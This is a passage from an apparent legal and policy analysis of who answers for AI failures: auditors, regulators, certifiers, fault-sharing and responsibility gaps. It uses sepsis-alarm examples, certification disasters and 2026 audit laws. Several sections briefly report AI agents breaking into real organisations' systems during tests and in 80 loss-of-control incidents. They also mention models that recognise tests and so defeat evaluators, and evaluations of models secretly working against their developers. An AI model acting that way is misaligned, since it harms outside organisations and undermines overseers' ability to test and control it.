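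The night doctor in the sepsis example would usually have a stronger defence. If the alarm stayed silent and the patient had no obvious symptoms, there was nothing to notice. That defence weakens if a nurse reported a dangerous drop in blood pressure and the doctor dismissed it because the alarm hadn't sounded.

An operator can test how well its own staff catch errors. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into the baggage scans their officers check, and count how many the officers find. The hospital group could similarly plant errors in a training copy of its records system, with staff working at their normal pace and patient load. The results would also help it show that its supervisors have the competence and support that Article 26 will require. If trained nurses catch only one planted error in five, the group should change the rota or the alarm before it disciplines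 anyone for missing a real error.

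## What approvers and auditors answer for

Suppose the sepsis alarm misses a patient, who dies. An investigation finds that a regulator cleared the alarm on thin evidence and that the vendor's auditor never tested it in a small hospital. The regulator and the auditor will usually be harder for the family to sue than the vendor or the hospital group. Approvers inside a company have less protection, and a claim over the chief medical officer's decision would go to the hospital group as the employer. Courts and legislatures had reasons for protecting public authorities and outside auditors, but as a result some of the people who should catch a fault lose little if they miss it.

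### English councils and bad foundations

In *Anns v Merton London Borough Council*, residents of a block of flats complained of cracked walls and sloping floors. The builder had made the foundations too shallow, and the residents argued that the council's inspector should have noticed. In 1977 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a council could owe a duty of care to people who later lived in a building it had inspected.

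The Lords overruled *Anns* 13 years later, in *Murphy v Brentwood District Council*. Thomas Murphy had bought a house built on a concrete raft over filled ground. The council had approved the raft on the advice of outside engineers, who missed errors in the calculations. The raft cracked, and Murphy sold the house for £35,000 below its value in good condition. Because the defect had injured nobody, the Lords classed his loss as purely economic and held that the council was not liable for it.

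The Lords reasoned that a council with such a duty would in effect guarantee every house to every later buyer, none of whom had paid for a guarantee. Parliament had already given owners a claim against builders in 1972, and they thought only Parliament should go further. But a buyer can't dig up the foundations, and the council's inspector may be the only outsider who sees them before the builder covers them. The rule also treats careful owners oddly, because someone who spots the cracks and moves out in time recovers nothing from the council, while the Lords left open whether a person injured by a falling wall could claim.

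Courts in Canada and New Zealand continued to hold councils liable. New Zealand's councils later paid a large part of the cost of repairing thousands of leaky homes, so the Lords' worry about public money was realistic. For AI, *Murphy* would protect a public authority that had approved a biased lending tool more than one that had approved an alarm whose defect caused a death, because the borrower's loss is financial.

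### Discretionary decisions in American law

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence. Its discretionary function exception bars such suits when an official had to make a policy judgement, even if the official abused that discretion.

In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the discretionary function exception to aircraft certification. In 1973 a fire that began in a lavatory killed most of the people on a Boeing 707 flying to Paris. The claimants argued that federal officials had certified the aircraft even though a waste bin did not meet the fire rules. The officials had only spot-checked the manufacturer's work. The Court held that spot-checking was itself a policy choice about how to use a small staff, and that courts should not second-guess such choices in suits for damages.

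*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited the exception. A baby caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that the government had licensed it without receiving test data that the rules required. The court held that the exception does not protect an official who skips a mandatory step, because the official has no discretion to skip it. Under these two cases, a patient's family could hardly ever sue the FDA for judging that the evidence for a sepsis alarm was good enough, but might have a case if the FDA had never obtained evidence that a rule required.

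The exception stops judges from running agencies through individual lawsuits. But it leaves injured people to bear the losses from light inspection, while every other taxpayer saves money. It also gives an agency a reason to keep its rules vague, since it can be sued for missing any step they make compulsory. State law often protects inspectors too. California's Government Code shields public bodies from most claims over negligent inspections of other people's property, discretionary permits and failures to enforce a law.

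### Auditors and the people who rely on them

In 1984 Caparo Industries bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical goods company, and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million. Caparo sued the auditors, claiming that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that the auditors owed a duty to the company and to its shareholders as a group, so that the shareholders could supervise the directors. The auditors owed no duty to an investor deciding whether to buy shares, even one who already held some.

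The American judge Benjamin Cardozo had given the main reason in 1931, when he warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." An invented AI audit shows the problem. An auditor charges $300,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a fault that leads to $1 billion in claims. The expected cost of those claims is

0.001 × $1,000,000,000 = $1,000,000

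or more than three times the fee. A sensible firm would refuse the work or charge far more. A legal cap of $50 million would reduce the expected cost to $50,000, which the firm could insure. So the argument about unlimited claims supports limiting an auditor's liability, but doesn't require removing it.

The usual objection to *Caparo* is that companies publish audited accounts because outsiders rely on them. The objection is stronger for AI. When an auditor overlooks a fraud, the client company often loses money and has a reason to sue. An AI vendor benefits from a lenient audit, at least until someone gets hurt, so the only party with a clear right to sue may be the one that wanted the leniency.

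People who are physically injured have a better chance of holding a certifier liable than those who only lose money. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified a home-built light aircraft whose propeller did not match its gearbox. It crashed, and the English Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed a duty to the injured passenger. A California court reached a similar result in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), which allowed a woman who slipped in new shoes to sue the magazine that had given them its *Good Housekeeping* seal. But in 1995 the House of Lords rejected a claim by cargo owners whose goods sank with a ship that a surveyor had let sail with temporary repairs. The auditor of a sepsis alarm therefore has more reason to worry about a claim from a patient's family than one from a hospital group that wasted money on the alarm. The family would still have to show that the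 certificate covered the danger, so a cautious auditor will word it narrowly.

### Three failures of checking

| | What the checker approved | Who paid the checker | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | The aircraft's design, partly through Boeing staff acting for the regulator | Boeing paid those staff; the public funded the regulator | 346 deaths in two crashes |
| PIP breast implants | The maker's quality system and design documents | PIP | About 300,000 women received the company's implants, many with unapproved silicone |
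| Brumadinho dam | The stability of a dam holding mining waste | Vale, the dam's owner | 270 deaths |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything and the manufacturer's staff know the design best. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor, which gave false readings in both 737 MAX crashes.

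Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation of the flight-control software within about four seconds. In an early simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this result and did not tell the agency. Boeing also gave the software much more control over the tail during development, and some FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn that the software could now operate at low speeds.

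In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to defer a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Most of the money went to airlines, and $500 million went to the crash victims' families. A jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot in 2022. The government later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and a judge rejected the guilty plea they then negotiated. In November 2025 he dismissed the charge at the government's request, although he doubted that this served the public interest. Boeing has settled most of the families' civil claims. The FAA was not a defendant in the criminal case, and *Varig* makes a claim against it for certifying the aircraft very hard to win. Congress responded to the crashes in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees may act for it and by barring manufacturers from interfering with them.

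The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland was its notified body, the kind of private assessor that also has a role under the AI Act. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's documents and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. PIP hid the unapproved silicone before each visit, and TÜV Rheinland neither tested an implant nor looked at the purchasing records. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

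A small calculation shows how much the appointments mattered. If each surprise visit had a 30 per cent chance of finding the silicone, and the chances were independent, eight visits would find it at least once with probability

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

The 30 per cent figure is invented. If a company knows when the visits are coming and clears the shelves, all eight fail for the same reason, so together they are worth little more than one visit. An AI model that can recognise a test creates the same problem for an evaluator.

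PIP collapsed, and a French court sentenced its founder to four years in prison, so the women turned to the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. One German patient argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body, as EU law calls such certifiers, has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must act if it has signs that a device may break the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim because TÜV Rheinland had had no such signs. In 2020 the same court accepted that patients could in principle claim against a notified body, and sent another case back to a lower court. French courts disagreed for years before the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The same factory visits thus led to opposite results in Germany and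 France. EU law on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years.

A waste dam at Vale's iron ore mine in Brumadinho, south-eastern Brazil, collapsed on 25 January 2019. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable the year before. The subsidiary's engineers had calculated a factor of safety of 1.09 against liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly behaves like a liquid. Specialists advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3.

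TÜV SÜD knew about the poor result because it had calculated it. Internal messages that prosecutors later released show that TÜV SÜD engineers worried that the dam would not pass and that Vale would press them to sign. According to prosecutors, Vale had brought in TÜV SÜD to replace another consultancy that had refused to certify the dam. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and maintains that its declarations were lawful.

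Vale agreed in 2021 to pay the state of Minas Gerais about 37.7 billion reais, roughly $7 billion at the time. In January 2020, prosecutors had charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, but the case had to restart in 2023 because of a dispute over which court should hear it. A federal court scheduled hearings from February 2026 into 2027. Victims also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where the first hearing took place in 2021.

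### What recurs in the three cases

In all three cases, the company seeking approval paid at least some of the people who did the checking. This arrangement can't fully explain the failures, since it produces sound certificates every day. The FAA's own officials, whom Boeing did not pay, also missed the danger of MCAS because they lacked the relevant facts.

The checks failed at different points, so a single reform would not have prevented all three disasters. Boeing's authorised employees knew of a bad test and did not pass it on, which calls for a duty to report directly to the regulator. TÜV Rheinland could have found the silicone by making surprise visits and looking at the invoices. TÜV SÜD's engineers needed a way to refuse without losing the client. A rule that the regulator must be told whenever a company replaces a checker who declined to sign might have helped most at Brumadinho.

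The cases also differed in who could pay. Boeing and Vale could afford very large sums, so most of the compensation did not depend on proving that a checker was at fault. PIP was bankrupt, which left the women to seek compensation from a certifier that the law only partly held to account. An auditor's liability therefore matters most when the developer is small or insolvent. The largest AI companies could pay for a good deal of harm, but a first serious claim might bankrupt a start-up selling a sepsis alarm to thirty hospitals.

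### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must write and publish a plan for catastrophic risks, update it each year, and report on new models before deploying them. Virginia has so far only asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors.

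If the audit mainly checks whether a developer followed its own plan, a developer with a weak plan could pass easily. TÜV Rheinland's certificate had a similar limit, since the firm checked PIP's procedures and documents but did not test the implants. An Illinois auditor who also tested the model could give the public better evidence, and the law's value will depend on how much testing auditors do.

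The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects reputation to keep auditors honest, but a ruined reputation seems to be an occasional and rather arbitrary punishment. The Coalition's example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after approving the books of the energy company Enron. That collapse followed a criminal conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court overturned three years later, when little of the firm remained. TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD are both still large certification companies.

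### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI systems and how. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) expressly states that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or use an AI system in the state.

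AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. It covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so an evaluator who only tests whether a model can break into a computer may fall outside it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the main rules on independence:

- An auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee does not count as one.
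- An auditor may not assess its own work, such as a control it designed for the client.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
- Nobody may audit a subject for which they had material responsibility at the client in the previous 12 months.

The third rule is weaker than the one in an early version of the bill, which barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the audit is finished, and may already be hoping for an offer while writing the report.

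AB 1405's requirements for the audit report are better. The auditor must describe anything in the audit's scope that it did not assess and any material gap in its access, and must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law. If TÜV Rheinland had faced such a rule, it would have had to consider whether to disclose that it had never seen PIP's purchasing records. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and the bill does not require either of them to publish it.

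An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General. The law also protects an auditor's employees if they report misconduct to the state. It does not give injured people a new right to sue the auditor, so they would have to rely on general negligence law. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court limited most ordinary negligence claims against financial auditors to the client, much as *Caparo* did in England. *Hanberry* suggests that a physically injured patient might have a stronger claim than an investor.

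SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier, the independent verification organisation. To qualify, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI risks. It may charge the developer a market rate, as long as payment does not depend on the result. However, the developer can still switch to a more lenient auditor the next year.

### What an audit is worth in court

Under SB 813, if someone sues claiming that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim. Earlier versions of the bill would have protected developers much more.

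| Version of SB 813 | Effect if a patient's family sued the developer of a certified alarm |
|---|---|
| First proposal | Certification would have been a defence to liability |
| Later amendment | The court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, unless the family rebutted this |
| Final law | The court may take the audit into account along with the other evidence |

The final wording is the best of these. A defence based on certification would have let an auditor's mistake defeat the family's claim against the developer, even though the auditor might owe the family nothing. It would also have made lenient auditors more valuable to developers. Giving audits no weight would have removed one reason to pay for a good one.

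Mondaq finds the exact meaning unclear but expects courts to treat an audit as a possible mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the developer. If the report warned that nobody had tested the alarm in small hospitals and the vendor sold it to one anyway, the family's lawyer would want to show the jury that warning. This risk may tempt a vendor to ask for a narrow audit, which makes the compulsory description of gaps useful.

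### When the rules start

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gives the Government Operations Agency two earlier deadlines for the work.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for independent verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
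| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | Starts 1 January 2029 | Not changed |

The order sets 1 December 2027 as the date for the register, although Mondaq's summary gives both that date and 1 May 2027. Registration will be optional for auditors for about 13 months from December 2027.

### The November recommendations

The order also required the agency to deliver recommendations by 16 November 2026, with advice from national experts. The agency had to consider placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, having those organisations verify the safety documents developers file, requiring a tested "kill switch", and widening the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the agency's document, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out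 on deadline day. Newsom announced it two days later.

The recommendations go well beyond the September laws. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state would write baseline safety standards, and developers would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. According to UA.News, auditors would need a licence and enough access to the models, and would have to give regulators unredacted findings. Reporting to regulators would be a major change from AB 1405, under which the client gets the report.

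State officials could also order a developer to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could ask a court to lift the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and withdraw the order once the danger passed.

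This power would make the state an approver of sorts, since it could shut down a system it had never formally approved. If officials failed to use the power and people died, California's immunities would probably protect the state from claims. That would be easier to accept if the law required officials to record why they decided against a shutdown, so that the legislature or an inquiry could examine the decision later.

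None of this is law yet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the shutdown power. The panel also wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The recommendations cover only catastrophic risks, so they would not directly help a rejected job applicant or a hospital patient.

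### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some companies have begun to give outside evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, a non-profit, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training.

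Depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of a model, and can question the staff who built it. This access is far more than TÜV Rheinland asked of PIP, and it could reveal problems before a release gate, when the developer can still change the training. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and the tasks, and ITPro does not mention any power to stop a training run, so the evaluators remain auditors rather than approvers.

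Goodfire's position is also unusual for an auditor because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, whom it will help debug models. This work is worthwhile, and Goodfire will publish its findings. But California bars auditors from assessing their own work, so a firm that helped design a fix probably could not later conduct a covered audit of it.

Evaluators also depend on the developers for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Other evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, that they have to be careful if they want a company to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

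METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows another kind of dependence. OpenAI provided free access to its models for the investigation, worth about $400,000, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR analysed the incident with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. A small non-profit might not have been able to afford the work otherwise, and the free access doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings. But related models may miss the same things, so an investigator should repeat at least part of the analysis with another company's model.

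### Who should choose and pay the evaluator

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the company or a firm it selected. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh, who works at the federation, compares this arrangement of company-selected testing to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for a good rating. She wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. California's panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, much as England's Building Control Independent Panel proposed for building inspectors.

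If auditors were assigned to developers, a developer could not replace one who refused to sign, which would address the incentive that probably mattered at Brumadinho. Assignment would not guarantee access, because a developer could still answer questions slowly or send a poorly informed engineer to meetings. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. With several groups involved, a developer would find it harder to punish a critical one, and outsiders could compare their reports.

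Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors may then struggle to persuade them to make deeper changes. The Nimrod safety case supports this. Voluntary access can produce more candid conversations, but a company can end it after a bad report, when the public most needs the evaluator. A legal minimum with room for additional voluntary work seems the better choice. Telling the regulator whenever a company ends an evaluator's access early would also help.

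### When a test harms an outsider

Auditors usually do harm by failing to notice something, but AI evaluators can also cause it directly. Some of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents got into real organisations' systems happened during tests involving Irregular, an outside company that evaluates the security of AI models. The developer and the tester disputed who was responsible for them.

Such a dispute is understandable. The developer knows the model best and decides which safeguards to switch off for the test, while the tester may design the task and build the network the model works in. Either could reasonably think the other had confirmed that the model could not reach the internet, just as the Hyatt's engineers and steel fabricator each thought the other had designed the connection.

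The rule in *Caparo* would give a tester little protection if an agent entered another company's systems during a test. The rule limits claims by people who relied on an auditor's opinion, and that company did not rely on one. It never agreed to the test and may not have known that the tester existed. If the tester carelessly left the network open, its position would be closer to that of a demolition firm that drops a wall on the house next door. The developer and the tester can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, but they can't take away the company's claim against either of them.

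In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the developer OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The new audit laws contain no rules for running a dangerous test safely. Before each such test, the developer and the tester could agree in writing which of them checks that the network is closed and which can stop the agents. Each should also have its own duty to report an escape, because each has a reason to hope that the other will report it.

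## Dividing responsibility when several parties contributed

If a developer and an outside tester are both liable for a break-in by an AI agent, a court has to decide how much each one pays. After an injury in a hospital, it may have to divide the payment among a vendor, a hospital group and an auditor, one of which may have no money.

### Splitting the loss

Suppose the hypothetical sepsis alarm fails to go off, and the patient survives but loses a leg. A court puts the loss at $1,000,000. It finds the vendor 50 per cent at fault for releasing an update it hadn't tested in small hospitals, the hospital group 30 per cent for leaving one nurse to watch six wards, and the auditor 20 per cent for certifying test results it hadn't read. The auditor is insolvent and pays nothing.

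If each party owes only its own share (several liability), the patient recovers $800,000 and has to bear the auditor's $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, who then settle up among themselves. If the solvent parties cover the missing share in proportion to their own, a party with share s pays

s / (1 − u)

of the loss, where u is the missing share. The vendor pays 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent, and the hospital group pays 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent.

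| | Shares alone | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays | $500,000 | $625,000 |
| Hospital group pays | $300,000 | $375,000 |
| Auditor pays | $0 | $0 |
| Patient recovers | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |

The EU's new product liability directive uses joint and several liability when more than one company is liable for the same damage. The rules vary among American states. In most California injury cases, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the patient's loss were economic, the patient would recover all of that plus 80 per cent of the other $400,000, for a total of $920,000.

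Defendants object that joint and several liability punishes whoever has money. If the hospital group were only 5 per cent responsible and everyone else were insolvent, it would still owe the full $1,000,000. That is harsh, but the group chose its vendor and could have asked who audited the alarm. The patient chose neither the vendor nor the auditor, so it seems fairer for the group to bear the risk that one of them can't pay.

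A party that has paid more than its share can bring a *contribution claim* against the others. The patient might sue only the hospital group, which is easy to find. To recover $625,000 from the vendor, the group would then have to prove what was wrong with the vendor's update.

### Contracts that shift the loss

An indemnity is a promise in a contract to cover another party's losses. Contracts can also cap what one party owes the other. These terms can change who ends up paying, but they don't reduce what the patient can claim.

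| Contract between vendor and hospital group | If the patient sues the hospital group | If the patient sues the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms | Vendor $625,000, group $375,000 | Vendor $625,000, group $375,000 |
| Vendor never owes the group more than $200,000 | Vendor $200,000, group $800,000 | Vendor $625,000, group $375,000 |
| Group indemnifies the vendor in full | Vendor $0, group $1,000,000 | Vendor $0, group $1,000,000 |

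With the cap, the hospital group's bill more than doubles if the patient sues it instead of the vendor. With the full indemnity, the party a court found less at fault pays everything, and the vendor loses a financial reason to test its updates. A large vendor can often insist on such terms. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that builds a small supplier's software into its product can agree in the contract not to reclaim compensation from that supplier.

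### Benavides v. Tesla

In its verdict against Tesla, a Florida jury divided fault between a driver and the company that made his driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for his dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. She died, and he was severely injured.

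In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages against the company as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most negligence cases in 2006, so these sums cover only Tesla's share. They total $42.6 million, which at 33 per cent implies a full loss of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million, more than four-fifths of the $243 million total, in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

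Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla argued that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side answers that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

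The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the award partly because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But a company can be one-third at fault and still have behaved recklessly. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant because punitive damages depend on the company's own conduct.

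Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general wants the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's own share of the loss, but about $387 million if based on the full loss, which would leave the jury's punitive award intact. The punitive damages may therefore also depend on how a court treats the fault shares.

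### Degrees of responsibility

Lawyers usually treat causation as a yes-or-no matter. The earlier definition of a cause, as a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions, matches the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares that test with Halpern's own definition. The driver and Tesla could both count as causes under the NESS test, but it would not show which of them contributed more.

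The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure of degree. They count the fewest other things that would have had to be different before one party's choice became decisive. If that number is k, the party's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

and a party that did not cause the outcome gets 0.

Suppose a hospital committee of three approves the alarm 3–0, where a majority is enough. If one member had voted no, the alarm would still have passed 2–1. A member's vote is decisive only if one other vote changes, so k is 1 and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Now suppose the vendor's test, the auditor's review and the hospital's silent trial all missed a fault, and catching it at any one of these stages would have stopped the alarm's deployment. Each was decisive by itself, so k is 0 and each party's degree is 1.

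The degrees add up to 1.5 in the committee case and 3 in the checks case. They can total more than 1 because each degree separately measures how close one party was to changing the outcome. Three people may each have been able to prevent the same accident. Legal shares, in contrast, divide a single sum of money, so if each of the three parties paid 100 per cent, the patient would receive three times the loss.

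A court could scale the degrees so that they add up to one, but every party in both examples would then get a third, and the difference between the examples would disappear. Degrees also leave out how badly each party behaved. On the victims' account of the car, there would have been no crash if McGee had watched the road or if the car had braked in time. He and Tesla therefore both had a degree of 1, but the jury assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla.

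The formula is useful for designing a gate. Under majority voting, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6 in an 11–0 vote and 1/501 in a 1,001–0 vote, so each member of a large committee bears little responsibility. If every member can veto the alarm, each member who approves it has a degree of responsibility of 1.

Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. Suppose a manager ends a nightly check that would have caught every sepsis case the alarm missed. If the manager should have known that the alarm misses 40 per cent of cases, the blame for any one patient's delayed treatment is 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. A manager who believed the alarm missed nothing would have a blame of 0 by their own beliefs, so a lawyer would ask what they ought to have known.

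Each party's degree of responsibility also depends on how someone describes the events. Suppose the vendor's update gave the patient too low a score, and the hospital group had separately switched off alerts on that ward. In a simple description, either fault was enough to silence the alarm, so each party's degree is 1/2. A more detailed description adds that no alert ever reached the switch, because the score was too low. The hospital group's degree then falls to 0 and the vendor's can rise to 1. Clearing a hospital that had switched off its alarm seems too generous. The Missouri licensing board's approach to the Hyatt engineers would handle this case better, because it didn't require proof that neglect had caused harm.

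The measure matches some ordinary judgements. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model was better at predicting how participants assigned responsibility than a simple test of whether one player's answer had changed the result. But the players had no professional duties, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions ignore intentions and the alternatives a person had.

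### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so its maker and operator cannot fully predict or control it. Blaming them would then be unfair, and blaming the machine would make no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they do.

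This argument doesn't apply to the many learned systems that stay fixed until someone updates them, such as Epic's first sepsis model. The vendor of a fixed alarm can't tell which patient it will miss next, but can measure that it misses four cases in ten. Not knowing which patient will be missed doesn't excuse the vendor, just as not knowing which customer will fall ill doesn't excuse a cook who serves undercooked chicken.

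The philosopher Deborah Johnson made a related reply in 2015. She argued that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices, because people decide whether to accept a technology that nobody can control. On this view, a company that releases an unpredictable system is responsible for taking the risk. The reply is strongest when the company knew what kind of harm to expect, and weaker when no competent developer had reason to foresee what the system did. After the first well-known incident, though, developers can no longer call that kind of harm unforeseeable.

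Strict liability closes the gap in compensation, but it doesn't give an angry family someone to blame, a problem the philosopher John Danaher has called a "retribution gap". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several gaps, including one in blame and another in officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public. That seems right, because an insurer can pay a family without any official explaining a decision. Others doubt that every gap is a problem. If everyone took proper care and no one could have foreseen the harm, it may simply have been an accident.

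### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied this "problem of many hands" to computing in 1996. In this problem, unlike in Matthias's argument, the knowledge needed to prevent the harm may exist, but it is spread among many people.

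A sepsis alarm could fail this way without any learning. A vendor's engineer changes how the model handles missing blood tests. A laboratory manager delays some results to save money, and a ward manager cuts the night shift because the alarm has worked well. Each decision looks reasonable to the person making it, but together they leave a patient without a risk score or a nurse.

One reply is to hold the organisation responsible, since it can set rules and connect information that no single employee has. This works well for compensation, but critics point out that shareholders or taxpayers then pay while the managers keep their jobs. Naming an approver for each gate helps if that person gets the information and can refuse. Otherwise, the approver becomes another moral crumple zone. The two replies are compatible, because the organisation can pay the patient while its approver answers for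 a decision that was really theirs.

### Finding out what happened

An investigator can't divide responsibility without knowing what would have happened if one party had acted differently. Running the old and new versions of the sepsis alarm on the patient's data can show whether the update mattered. For that test, someone has to keep a record of the sensitivity setting and the time each piece of data arrived. The hospital's records should show whether an alert reached a screen and who answered it.

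An investigator needs to run a system many times if it produces text partly at random. By the rule of three, it takes about 150 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a mistake that occurs once in 50 runs.

The party holding the records may also be the one under suspicion. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it could not find important crash data, which an expert working for the victims later recovered from the car's computer (Washington Post, 2025). Tesla said it had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden it. Sending a copy of the logs to an independent party immediately after a serious incident would avoid such disputes.

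### The Medicare portal

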